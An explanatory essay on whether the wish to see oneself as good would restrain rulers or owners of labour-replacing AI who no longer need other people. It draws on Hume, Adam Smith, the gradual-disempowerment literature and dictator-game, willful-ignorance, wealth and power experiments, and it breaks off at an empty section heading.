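# Does the wish to see oneself as good restrain powerful people who no longer need anyone else?

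## What is moral self-image, and what would it mean not to need other people?

Moral self-image is a person's own view of how good they are. Most people want to keep that view favourable even when nobody is watching, and this wish can stop them from doing harm that would go unpunished. Philosophers have discussed the wish for centuries, but it has lately gained practical importance because of labour-replacing AI, which would do nearly all paid human work better or more cheaply than people can. Some writers expect such AI to leave a few people in control of everything they need, with no use for anyone else. Those few would then need reasons of their own to keep treating everyone else decently, and one such reason might be the wish to see themselves as good.

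Suppose a ules governs two million people, and machines grow the food, run the power stations, write the software and provide security. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who builds a totally loyal army and police force of drones and robots and uses it to crush uprisings. Private owners could end up in the same position. A 2023 essay, *The benevolence of the butcher*, describes a scenario in which some 10,000 people own all the automated labour, trade among themselves and leave the rest of humanity to fend for itself. The ruler's two million people have nothing to sell that she would buy, and no way to hurt her. They are her dependants, people whose welfare rests on the choices of someone far more powerful. She could feed and house them, or clear them off land she wants for something else.

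### Five motives and one hospital

Say the ruler pays for a hospital in a town near her capital. Material interest would be reason enough if the patients worked in her factories and produced more when healthy. So would fear, if the town might riot or shelter a rival once the hospital closed. She might be protecting her reputation, which is how good other people think she is, because visiting heads of state would hear about the closure and think less of her. Or she might act from altruism, caring about the patients' welfare for its own sake and not for her reputation or her opinion of herself. If her motive is moral self-image, she keeps the hospital open because she would see herself as someone who lets sick people die if she closed it.

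These motives lapse under different conditions. Robot workers remove the ruler's material interest, and robot guards remove her fear. Reputation stops mattering if nobody whose opinion she values will find out, or if those people don't care about hospitals. Altruism and moral self-image both survive secrecy, and in an ordinary year the patients could not tell which one led her to fund the hospital. The two motives lead to different behavior when the ruler can think well of herself without doing any good. An altruist who heard that the hospital was killing patients would want to read the inspector's report, and she would be delighted if a rival opened a better hospital. A ruler who was mainly protecting her self-image might leave the report unread and resent the rival.

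The evidence to look for is good treatment that continues, with no audience, after the dependants have stopped being useful or dangerous. To separate moral self-image from altruism as well, researchers would have to give the powerful person an easy way to feel like a good person without helping, and see whether the help stops. Experimenters can arrange that in a laboratory, but historical cases rarely meet these conditions. Somebody is nearly always watching. Customs also outlive the reasons for them, so ten years of continued kindness may only be habit.

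Powerful people's statements about their own motives are weaker evidence than their actions. Adam Smith observed in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* that a man who does a fine thing may want both to deserve praise and to receive it, and that he often does not know how much each wish moved him. Onlookers know even less, and in Smith's view they judge his motives according to whether they like him.

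### Hume's powerless creatures

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described something very close to the ruler's position in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He argued that justice, by which he chiefly meant the rules of property, exists only because it is useful. To show this, he imagined changes in the circumstances of human life and considered whether justice would still have a point. In a besieged city, starving people would take what food they could find. In a world of limitless plenty, nobody would have thought of property.

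Then he imagined a rational species living among us, but so weak in body and mind that it could not resist us and could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He concluded that the laws of humanity would oblige us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but that justice would not restrain us. They would hold their possessions only by our permission, and only our compassion and kindness would protect them.

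That claim is about what the strong would owe, but Hume's next paragraph is discouraging about what they actually do. Animals, he wrote, are plainly in this situation. Europeans had imagined that the peoples they called Indians were in it too, and had thrown off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity", so in his own example kindness gave way along with justice. He also mentioned women, whom men in many nations had reduced to something like slavery. He thought men had the bodily strength to keep up this tyranny, but women could commonly break it through charm and social skill. He left out women's work, which men also needed. Even so, his example suggests that people who cannot fight back may still have some power over the strong, if the strong want affection or approval that force cannot get.

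Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, distinguishes justice, which holds among people who are vulnerable to each other, from humanity, which governs how we act towards those to whom we are not vulnerable. She thinks humanity protects the weak badly. People can feel for any creature that suffers, but they mostly act for family, friends and neighbours, and nobody counts as vicious for doing no more than that. Even towards those close to us, acting humanely is admirable but largely left to inclination. Hume recognised some firm duties of care, such as a father's to his children and a rich man's to the needy, but he offered no way to enforce them on someone nobody can resist.

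Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, reads the passage more charitably. Children do not make the laws, yet adults' laws give them rights, and the superior creatures' rules might likewise protect the inferior ones. But the weak cannot depend on that protection, and they resent being at the mercy of their superiors. Her reading also seems to describe the two million better. They might live comfortably for decades without any way to make that comfort last.

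Hume expected every social virtue except justice to flourish in a world of limitless plenty. In that world everyone can reach the plenty, so if someone takes a thing of mine, I can pick up another just as good. His prediction doesn't carry over to a world of abundant AI if a few people own the machines that produce the plenty, because everyone else has to ask them for a share.

### Smith's answer

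Hume leaves his powerless creatures to depend on altruism. Smith thought altruism was far too weak to depend on, and relied instead on something very like moral self-image, which he called the love of praise-worthiness. People want praise, he argued, but they also want to be something that deserves praise, "though it should be praised by nobody". Actual onlookers, whom he called "the man without", can satisfy the wish for praise, but only conscience, "the man within", can satisfy the wish to deserve it. He pictured conscience as an impartial spectator who knows all the facts. His most striking evidence was that murderers who had escaped all suspicion sometimes confessed because they could not bear what they knew about themselves.

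Adam Smith's best-known argument for this view in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* concerns an earthquake that swallows China. A humane European hears the news, expresses his sorrow, reflects on the uncertainty of life, and sleeps soundly. If he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, he would lie awake all night. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing a hundred million strangers to save the finger. His sympathy, which Smith called a "feeble spark of benevolence", is too faint to explain that horror. Smith attributed the man's restraint to a stronger love, that of "the grandeur, and dignity, and superiority of our own characters".

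Hume thinks justice lapses when the weak cannot make their resentment felt. Smith thinks it still binds the strong, because the man within reminds them that they would deserve resentment, whether or not anyone can act on it. If Smith is right, the two million still have some hold on the person who rules them, even with no weapon and nothing to sell.

Smith's own text gives reasons to doubt how strong this restraint is. A little finger is a small thing to give up, and he only asserts that the world has never produced a villain who would sacrifice millions of lives to save one. He applied the restraint to cases where other people's happiness depends on our conduct. Where it does not, he thought indifference natural and even wise, which gives a ruler a motive to persuade herself that she did not cause the town's troubles. He also conceded that habitual wrongdoers hardly feel disgrace at all,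 and that conscience, which he called "the man within", loses confidence when all the real onlookers take the other side.

Readers of Smith disagree about where this love comes from. Some take it to be an original part of human nature. *Love Redirected* (Sivertsen 2017) argues that it has to develop. We begin by wanting praise from the people around us, and later turn that desire towards the imagined spectator. On this account, infants seem to have a rough moral compass, but it favours themselves and their own group until upbringing corrects it. If this is right, the restraint grows out of a time when the person needed other people's approval. Everyone who holds power today has lived through such a time, but a grandchild raised among obedient machines might not.

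### What the powerful need other people for

Material dependence is the powerful party's need for other people's labour, taxes, military service or obedience. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this need has shaped the way governments treat the people they govern. States wanted educated workers and willing soldiers, so they had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Labour's share of national income in the United States has been roughly 60 per cent for over a century, which gives an idea of how much states stood to lose by neglecting workers.

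Governments also need soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services. These people come from the population, so a government that harms the population too badly risks its guards turning on it or standing aside, and an individual soldier can refuse an order to shoot. The least visible need is for the public's obedience. Governments collect taxes and keep order mostly because people go along with it, since nobody could coerce everyone all the time.

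Better AI will not automatically end a ruler's dependence on workers for tax revenue. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), an economic model of public finances, finds that automation worsens government deficits when it lowers labour's share of income, because governments currently tax labour at a higher rate than capital. In the model's baseline case, wages rise even as labour's share falls, so partial automation can leave workers richer and the government still in need of them. A ruler could do without workers only if machines replaced nearly all of them and taxes shifted to the machines.

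The need for recognition, meaning the wish for other people's admiration or approval, is a separate need that can outlast material dependence. Once machines supply everything, a ruler no longer needs a good reputation to attract lenders, allies or employees, but being admired is still pleasant. Smith thought very few people could be content with privately knowing their own merit unless others acknowledged it, so a ruler with a full staff of robots may still want an audience. This may or may not help her dependants, since she might care only about the admiration of other rulers, who might admire her palace rather than how she treats her dependants. It also complicates the evidence, because public kindness that continues after people have stopped being useful may be a bid for admiration.

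### The argument that only benevolence would be left

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies will lose their incentive to care about ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by describing how institutions drift away from human interests without anyone planning it. Combined with the butcher essay, these works make the following argument.

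1. Governments and companies look after ordinary people largely because they need them. Voting and consumer choice help too, but much of the protection comes from the need itself, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.
2. Earlier machines multiplied human work, so they still required a human. AI can take the human's place. As *The benevolence of the butcher* has it, "a thousand times zero is zero".
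3. Income then comes from owning machines, land and energy, and governments live on taxes from AI profits. Money spent on educating the population or keeping it healthy no longer comes back as revenue.
4. People also lose the means to insist. A strike withdraws labour that nobody wants, and a robot army will not change sides out of sympathy.
5. Competition pushes in the same direction, because a company or state that keeps people on at a cost loses ground to one that does not.
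6. Whatever good treatment people receive after that, they receive because the powerful choose to give it.

The essay's title comes from Smith's remark that we expect our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. The essay applies this to a proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to tax capital and pay everyone a basic income. It objects that once the owners of AI need nobody, the basic income would depend on their benevolence rather than their self-interest.

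The claim that care follows need has real support, but need cannot be the whole explanation. States that live on oil revenue are less accountable to their citizens, though they differ widely in how well they treat them. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, relies partly on the oil comparison to conclude that governments should pass such taxes now, while they still have a reason to. Yet many countries spend heavily on people who will never work or fight, such as the severely disabled and the very old. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that those people have relatives who work and vote, but this does not show that the spending would stop if the relatives lost their jobs. Laws and moral beliefs can persist for some time after the need for people is gone, though nobody knows how long.

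The point about competition holds only while a ruler has serious rivals, and she can still be worrying about them long after she stops needing subjects. A ruler without rivals is free to be generous, but ten rulers in an arms race may not be, however much each would like to think well of herself.

Drago and Laine do not think the outcome is inevitable. They want to protect the world against AI catastrophes, put AI into ordinary people's hands and strengthen democratic institutions. These remedies would keep people necessary, or able to insist on being treated well, so that they would not have to rely on anyone's goodness. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human influence.

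"Benevolence" is a loose word for what would be left if such remedies failed. It could mean altruism, moral self-image or a desire for praise, which fail under different conditions. *The benevolence of the butcher* treats them as one thing and expects little of it. The essay allows that some companies already pay workers more fairly, or pollute less, than good publicity requires, but predicts that they will remain the exception as long as incentives discourage such conduct.

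## How do people treat the powerless when nobody can see or punish them?

In an economics experiment called the dictator game, the experimenter gives one participant, the dictator, a sum of money, often $10, and the dictator decides how much to give a stranger. The stranger has no say, cannot retaliate and normally never learns who the dictator is. A dictator who wanted only money would keep all of it. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled the results of many such experiments and found that 64 per cent of dictators give something, and that the average gift is 28.3 per cent of the money.

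Material interest and fear don't explain gifts in an ordinary dictator game, but the gifts may also reflect something besides altruism or moral self-image, because two onlookers remain. The experimenter can see what each dictator gives, and the stranger learns how much somebody gave. The gifts are therefore limited evidence that a ruler who needs nothing from people would treat them well. Researchers have removed these onlookers one at a time. They have also changed what the dictator may do with the money and what she must know before she decides.

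### Hiding the choice from the experimenter

Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, suspected that students gave because the experimenter was watching. A student might worry that a greedy choice would count against her when the laboratory next recruited, or simply dislike looking greedy. So they made it impossible for anyone to find out what each student had chosen. In each session a student monitor handed out fourteen unmarked envelopes. Twelve held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two held only blank slips. Each dictator opened her envelope inside a large cardboard box at the back of the room, kept any ten pieces of paper, and returned the rest, so every returned envelope felt equally thick. A recipient who found only blank slips could not be sure that anyone had been mean, since the envelope might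 never have held money.

Two-thirds of the 36 dictators gave nothing, and 84 per cent gave nothing or one dollar. Two split the money evenly, and one gave away nine dollars. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that generosity in these games is mainly a response to other people's expectations, not a private taste for fairness. They may be right, but a third of the students gave away real money when nobody could ever give them credit for it. *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) put the rate of sharing in a similar, fully anonymous game at about 40 per cent. The cardboard box may also have hinted to students that the researchers expected them to keep the money, since the researchers had gone to such lengths to hide their choices.

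### Letting the dictator take

In the usual game, the most selfish thing a dictator can do is keep all her money. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) reports an experiment in which some student dictators could also take money from the other player. Both players received $5, and the dictator received a further $5. When dictators could only give away some or all of the extra money, 17 of 24 (71 per cent) gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other player, only 35 per cent gave anything. When they could take up to $5, 10 per cent gave, and the median dictator took $4.50.

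The new option did not make giving more expensive. A dictator who wanted the other player to have $2 more could still hand over $2, so if concern for the recipient explained the gifts in the ordinary version, most of them should have remained. List suggested that the option to take changes the social norm and gives the dictator "moral authority" to give nothing. The option also changes what she can conclude about herself, because if she could have taken the other player's money and didn't, she can keep all of her own and still feel fairly decent.

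Bardsley found a similar result in an experiment where dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. In 2014, Zhang and Ortmann reanalyzed the pooled evidence and concluded that an option to take substantially reduces giving. Engel's earlier analysis had reported no significant effect, but Zhang and Ortmann found a problem in how it had coded the experiments with that option.

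The results were more encouraging in List's last version, where both players first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour. Two-thirds of the 47 dictators neither gave nor took anything, 28 per cent took some money, and 6 per cent gave some. Hume expected powerless creatures to hold their possessions only by our permission. The strangers in this game were in that position, since nobody would have stopped the students from taking their earnings, but most students left the money alone.

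People also seem more reluctant to take money than to withhold it when the final sums are the same. *Taking games* (Flage, 2025) pooled 39 experiments in which the recipient started with the money and the dictator decided how much to take. Recipients ended up with 35.5 per cent of the money, compared with 27.5 per cent when the dictator started with it. Results varied between studies, and a few found the opposite. But in one experiment that Flage describes, a large majority of dictators chose a giving game over a taking game with identical payoffs, and were willing to give up a good part of their money to avoid taking. This reluctance would help dependants who already own what they need. A ruler might hesitate to seize her subjects' farms but feel much less discomfort about failing to build them a hospital.

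### Paying to keep the recipient in the dark

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested whether people would pay to avoid a dictator game, in which one player decides how to split money with another. Forty students each wrote down how they would divide $10 with a stranger in the room. Before the stranger heard about the game, the researchers offered each student $9 to leave quietly. The stranger would then get nothing and never know there had been money to share.

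A dictator who cared only about money should refuse the offer to leave with $9, because she could stay and keep $10. One who also cared about the stranger's welfare should refuse too, because she could stay, keep $9 and give the stranger $1. Eleven of the 40 dictators accepted, as did 9 of 21 in a second experiment. Of the 43 dictators across both experiments who had decided to give something, 17 took the gift back by leaving.

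The researchers also ran a private version with 24 dictators, in which any gift reached the recipient as an unexplained bonus for a different task. Only one of the 24 paid to leave. Dana and colleagues inferred that the dictators who left the non-private version had paid to escape the recipient's expectations. In their formula, a dictator's satisfaction equals the money she keeps, minus some number *a* times the gap between what she thinks the recipient expects and what she gives. If the recipient expects $5 and *a* is 0.5, her satisfaction is 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.50 when she keeps everything and 5 when she gives $5. It is 9 when she leaves, because a recipient who doesn't know about the game expects nothing.

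This is a concern for reputation, even though the recipient would never know whose reputation it was. Moral self-image explains it less well, because a dictator who leaves still knows what she has done. If she had wanted an excuse for herself, such as no longer having a choice to make, she should have been just as willing to pay for it in the private game. Thirteen of the 24 private dictators still gave something, and the average gift was $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the ordinary game that the researchers ran alongside it. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance.

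Winking (2014), in *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game*, repeated the comparison online with 383 people who each had a dollar to divide. Hiding the game from recipients raised the share who gave nothing from 49 to 57 per cent, a difference that could again be due to chance. In another version, recipients heard about the game only if the dictator gave nothing. The share who gave nothing dropped to 34 per cent, while the share who gave the minimum of five cents rose from 5 to 16 per cent. So some people will give a little to keep the recipient from finding out about the game, but most of those who give would apparently do so whether or not the recipient knew.

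Outside the laboratory, people can often avoid being asked for help. Dana and colleagues describe a 1973 study by Gaertner, in which a Black caller told white Americans that he had dialled a wrong number with his last dime and needed someone to call a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but they were also more likely to hang up before he could ask.

Dana and colleagues compare their exit option to the ring of Gyges in Plato's *Republic*, which made its wearer invisible and let him murder a king and take the throne. In their view, invisibility frees people to do wrong more than power does, because someone whom nobody can punish may still mind being seen. A ruler with a robot army is powerful but not invisible, and her subjects know she closed the hospital. If some students will give up a dollar to avoid disappointing an anonymous stranger, she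 might mind her subjects' low opinion of her too. She could avoid it by keeping the hospital open, or by hiding from them that she could afford to.

### Choosing not to know

The exit option keeps the recipient ignorant, but Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, let dictators avoid learning how their own choice would affect the recipient. Each dictator chose between option A, which paid her $6, and option B, which paid her $5. The recipient's payment from each option depended on which of two equally likely versions of the game they were playing.

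| Version | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | Dictator $6, recipient $1 | Dictator $5, recipient $5 |
| Interests agree | Dictator $6, recipient $5 | Dictator $5, recipient $1 |

When the researchers showed dictators that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, 74 per cent gave up a dollar and chose B. A second group saw only their own payoffs, with a button that would reveal the recipient's for free. If concern for the recipient had motivated the 74 per cent, a similar share of the second group should have wanted to know which option would hurt him. Yet 44 per cent of them never pressed the button, and the second group was significantly less generous. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, "either to themselves or others". The dictators who didn't press the button avoided information in the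 same way as the ruler who leaves the inspector's report on her hospital unread.

The words "or others" leave open whether people are protecting their self-image or their reputation. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment under double-blind conditions, where the experimenter could not link choices to people, and confirmed the result. Fear of the experimenter's opinion is therefore a poor explanation.

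*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) later supported the finding on a much larger scale, pooling 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. Forty per cent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when everyone was given it. The pattern was consistent with people looking for excuses that let them keep a good opinion of themselves.

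*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) examines how consistent the effect is. Across 14 studies that used the original game, 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45 per cent) stayed ignorant, almost exactly the original rate. Rates in individual studies ranged from 16 to 73 per cent, and researchers can explain only some of the variation. Ignorance is more common under time pressure and less common when being fair means giving up less money. Putting the choice to look and the choice of payoff on separate screens reduced ignorance substantially in one study and made almost no difference in another. Some experiments, including one with Norwegian participants, found no effect.

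Some of the 40 per cent who skip the facts are not avoiding them deliberately. Grossman and Hua note that inattention, limited memory and short-sighted reasoning may account for a sizeable part of the ignorance. Exley and Kessler (2023) tested directly whether people avoid information to protect their image, and found that they do, but less than earlier work had suggested.

### How a cheap excuse changes the choice

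The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in papers from 2006 and 2011, modelled people as judging their own characters much as a stranger would, by looking at what they have done. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews the research that grew from this idea, which treats identity as beliefs about one's own traits, values, goals and social ties. A person who cares about those beliefs will choose partly on the basis of what she will infer about herself from her choice, which economists call self-signalling. The usual explanation for why she would need to infer her own motives is that people see them dimly and soon forget them, but remember their actions.

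A simple version of the model needs one line:

satisfaction = *m* + *v* × *p*

Here *m* is the money she keeps, *v* is the dollar value she places on being certain that she is a good person, and *p* is how likely she thinks it is that she is one, looking back on what she did. An altruist's satisfaction would also depend on how the recipient fares.

Suppose 100 people play the game in the table. Ninety are good, meaning they choose the fair option whenever they know which it is. The other ten don't care about the recipient, but being certain that she was one of the ninety would be worth $2 to each of them. Afterwards, each player will remember what she did but not why.

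Suppose first that everyone can see that interests conflict. If one of the ten takes A, she gets $6 and proves to herself that she is not good, so *p* is 0 and her total is $6. If she takes B, she gets $5, and *p* is 0.9 because 90 of the 100 people who choose B are good. That is worth $1.80 to her, which brings her total to $6.80, so she chooses the fair option even though she doesn't care about the recipient.

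Suppose the recipient's payoffs are now hidden behind a button, and 40 of the good people don't press it because they are in a hurry or fail to notice it. They take A, which is reasonable, since on average the recipient does equally well from either option. If one of the ten also ignores the button, she gets $6 and belongs to a group of 50 people, of whom 40 are good. Her *p* is 0.8, which is worth $1.60, so her total is 7.60. If she pressed the button, she would join a group of only good people, and her *p* would be 1. But half the time she would discover a conflict and have to take B to stay in that group, so her money would average $5.50 and her total would be 7.50. She therefore leaves the button alone, for a gain of ten cents. She behaved fairly when the payoffs were visible, but now she takes $6 and, half the time, leaves the recipient with $1.

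The excuse works only because some good people use it too. If all ninety pressed the button, not pressing it would identify her as one of the ten, so her total would fall to 6 and she would do better to look. In *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and van der Weele (2017) analyse a fuller model of this kind and show that ignorance can help a person keep believing she would have acted well if she had known. An experiment by Grossman, which Grossman and Hua summarise, fits this idea. People stayed ignorant most often when ignorance was the default, less often when they had to choose whether to learn the facts, and least often when they would see the facts unless they declined, because a refusal to look is harder to pass off as an oversight.

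### How much of the giving is self-image?

In ordinary dictator games, about 64% of dictators give, compared with perhaps 35 to 40% when nobody can find out. This suggests that roughly 25 to 30% give because of what others would think. That estimate could be well off, because it compares different experiments with different students. Those who still give anonymously must be acting from altruism or a wish to see themselves as good, but anonymity alone doesn't show which.

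Giving people an excuse to act selfishly can partly separate concern for self-image from altruism, because an altruist has no use for an excuse. The best available estimate of the excuse's effect comes from Vu and colleagues, who measured a fall of 15.6 percentage points in altruistic choices when people could avoid learning how their choices affected others. As a measure of self-image, this estimate may be too low or too high. It misses people who find out and then act fairly because they would think badly of themselves for not finding out. But it also includes altruists who overlook the button that reveals the consequences, although they aren't protecting their self-image. Nobody has yet reliably measured the effect of either motive.

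Part of the giving also comes from being in an experiment. List points out that an authority figure has just handed the dictator money and is now asking whether she would like to share it. In ordinary life, few people send cash to anonymous strangers. The setting can also discourage giving. Some of the students whom Dana and colleagues interviewed afterwards thought they ought to keep all $10, and they might have been more generous with a different idea of what was proper.

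One famous finding about self-image failed to replicate. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported in 2008 that students who tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a paid test than students who recalled books they had read at school. They argued that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, and that a moral reminder lowers that limit. In 2018, researchers published the combined results of 25 laboratories that had repeated the experiment with 5,786 participants, and the reminder did not reduce cheating. People may still care about seeing themselves as honest, but these results give little reason to expect such a reminder to restrain a ruler.

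*Social mindfulness is normative when costs are low* (Engel and Van Lange, 2021) reports that 60 to 70 per cent of people perform small acts of consideration when they give up almost nothing by doing so. When they had to give up slightly more, the vast majority stopped. Most people will not sacrifice much to do these favours, whatever mixture of altruism and self-image motivates them.

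## Do wealth and power weaken the wish to be good?

The students who played dictator games controlled a few dollars for a few minutes. Someone who has controlled a country's wealth and weapons for twenty years might care less about being good, or might need to do much less to see herself as good.

People explain the misconduct of the powerful in three main ways. The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt, meaning that it makes people worse. Robert Caro, the biographer of Lyndon Johnson, says that power reveals, because people who can finally do as they like show what they wanted all along. Others blame selection, arguing that callous people want power more and will do more to get it. These explanations lead to different predictions about a ruler whom nobody can remove.

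| Explanation | How a secure ruler would behave | What would protect her dependants |
|---|---|---|
| Power corrupts | Worse the longer she rules, even if she began with good intentions | Limits on how much power anyone holds, and for how long |
| Power reveals | According to the values she brought with her, good or bad | Choosing someone with good values |
| Bad people seek power | Badly from the start | Keeping callous people out |

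All three can be partly true, but they have different implications for moral self-image. If power corrupts, the ruler stops caring about being good, or still cares but lowers her standard, just when the people who depend on her have little else to rely on. If power reveals, the wish to be good should influence her more once she is secure, because fear and ambition no longer compete with it. If callous people win power, she may never have cared much about being good.

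### Are rich people less decent?

Wealth gives people a mild form of the ruler's independence, since a rich household can buy help that a poor one has to ask for. Piff, Stancato and colleagues argued in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (2012) that this independence leads people to put themselves first, and reported seven studies in support. At a four-way stop in California, observers graded 274 cars from 1 to 5 by make, age and appearance, and the drivers of higher-status cars were more likely to cut in front of others. At a pedestrian crossing, 35 per cent of 152 drivers failed to stop for a waiting pedestrian, and drivers of higher-status cars were again the more likely offenders. In the laboratory, about 130 people compared themselves with people at the very top or very bottom of society. The researchers then offered them sweets from a jar that would otherwise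 go to children nearby. Those who had compared themselves with the bottom, and so felt higher in rank, took 1.17 sweets on average, against 0.60 for the others.

These famous findings have not held up well. Most results only just reached statistical significance, and the psychologist Gregory Francis argued within months that publication bias had contaminated them. Greitemeyer (2023), in *The relationship between social class and unethical and prosocial (traffic) behavior*, repeated the crossing study with 374 drivers in Austria and found no link between the status of the car and the driver's conduct. Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Social status and unethical behavior*, repeated both traffic studies with larger samples and an analysis plan registered in advance, and also found no link. FORRT's replication database entry, *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, lists two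 failures and one mixed result. Greitemeyer does cite three successful replications, but the original claim now looks doubtful.

*Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior in a field experiment* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2021) reports very different results from a Dutch city. The researchers or their helpers, dressed in postal uniforms, deliberately delivered envelopes to the wrong address. Half of the 360 households were rich, with average wealth of about €2.5 million, and half were poor, with about €27,000. The envelopes were thin enough to show a card from a grandfather to his grandson, along with either cash (€5 or €20) or a bank-transfer card that only the grandson could use. Sending the envelope on took about three minutes, and recipients did not know that researchers would find out what happened to it.

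The rich households returned 81 per cent of the envelopes and the poor ones 38 per cent. Some of that gap reflects need. Poor households' return rate fell by roughly eight percentage points with each week after payday, and they were much less likely to return cash than transfer cards. But rich households were still 31 percentage points more likely to return envelopes containing cards, which were worthless to whoever kept them, after allowing for payday and the distance to a postbox.

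Since the householders had no audience, most of them presumably acted from altruism or a wish to think of themselves as decent. One follow-up test gives weak evidence of the second motive. Andreoni and his co-authors offered other households €20 to post back an envelope for a study of postal services. Poor households posted 60 per cent of the envelopes, somewhat more than poor households had returned when they gained nothing. Rich households posted 69 per cent, 17 percentage points less than rich households had returned as a favour to a stranger. Perhaps the rich enjoyed being helpful and got no such pleasure from a paid errand. But they may not have wanted €20 or cared about postal research, and only 90 households took part.

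*Social class and prosociality* (2025), a much larger analysis by a team at the Institute of Psychology, Chinese Academy of Sciences, pooled 471 studies with 2.34 million participants. It also found that people from higher social classes were more helpful and cooperative than people from lower ones, but only slightly. The type of help matters too. In an experiment that PsyPost describes in *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money*, higher-status people were less generous when they had to share their time.

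### Millionaires and a partner who can refuse

None of this shows whether rich people behave differently towards someone who has no power over them. Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy tested that in *Giving behavior of millionaires* (2015). They recruited hundreds of people with at least €1 million in the bank and gave them €100 to divide with a person on a low income. Some played the dictator game, in which the partner has no say in the split. Others played the ultimatum game, in which the partner can refuse the offer and leave both players with nothing.

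Ordinary participants typically offer about 40 per cent in the ultimatum game and, as the pooled results showed, about 28 per cent in the dictator game. The difference roughly measures how much better people behave when the other person can hurt them. The millionaires gave more to the partner who had to accept any offer, roughly 70 per cent of the money on average, which was more than researchers had seen in any earlier experiment of this kind.

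This is the most encouraging result for the ruler's two million subjects, because the partner's weakness seems to have made the millionaires kinder. They probably saw the two games differently. Giving to a poor person who can only receive feels like charity, and it is an easy way to feel generous. Once he can refuse, he becomes someone to bargain with, and millionaires are good at bargaining. If so, a ruler might be generous to subjects who wait for her gifts and much less generous to those who make demands.

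The small sums also limit what we can learn from the experiment. For a person with €1 million, €100 is one ten-thousandth of their wealth. The same fraction for one of Andreoni's poor households would be €2.72. A millionaire could therefore think well of himself after giving up very little, and the experiment didn't test what he would do if the poor person's home stood on land he wanted. The participants had also volunteered, and volunteers may be kinder than people who ignore the invitation.

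### What power does to inhibition

A millionaire who returns a letter or gives away €100 is independent of other people but doesn't rule them. Psychologists have studied power separately, mostly by putting people in charge of others for an hour or asking them to write about a time when they were in charge. The leading theory, which Dacher Keltner and colleagues proposed in 2003, is that power makes people attend to rewards, feel good and act with less inhibition, while lacking power makes them watchful and cautious. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) tested this on 813 samples with nearly 270,000 participants and found good support for it. Power affected behaviour mainly by changing how people felt. The W. P. Carey School of Business, at lead researcher Tyler Sabey's university, emphasises the same point in its summary, *Why power makes people bolder* (2026).

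Less inhibition could make a person kinder or crueller, depending on what she had been holding back. Wei and Jiao (2024), in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, examined helpful and harmful behaviour separately in a smaller meta-analysis of 245 samples. Power correlated at 0.21 with constructive boldness, such as speaking up and sharing knowledge, and at 0.19 with competitive, dishonest, aggressive or self-serving acts. Its correlation with altruism and helping was −0.07, which could be due to chance. The correlation of 0.19 is modest, since power would account for less than 4 per cent of the differences in bad behaviour between people.

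Wei and Jiao also found that feeling powerful predicted behaviour far better than holding a high position. Many real rulers hold enormous power but feel besieged. A ruler with a loyal robot army could feel as powerful as she is, so power might affect her behaviour more than it affects theirs.

### Leaders who could pay themselves

The best experimental evidence that power corrupts comes from a game played for real money. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues put some participants in charge of small groups and let them decide everyone's pay. Leaders could choose an option that benefited the whole group, or one that raised their own earnings but reduced the group's total. The researchers varied how many followers each leader had and how much discretion the leader had over them. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders with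 more followers were more corrupt, as were those with more discretion.

In the second study, 240 participants played repeatedly. Those who had scored high on honesty took less at first, as one would expect if power reveals character, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Leaders with both a lot of power and naturally high testosterone were the most corrupt. Mead and colleagues (2018) examined narcissism as a possible explanation and found that power increased feelings of entitlement among people with high testosterone. An entitled leader can take more than her share without thinking worse of herself, because she believes she deserves it.

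Part of the effect of discretion may come from opportunity, since leaders with more options have more ways to take money. But these leaders controlled real money and the researchers watched them change, so the evidence is stronger than most in this field, which relies on people's memories of having power.

### Strict with others, lenient with oneself

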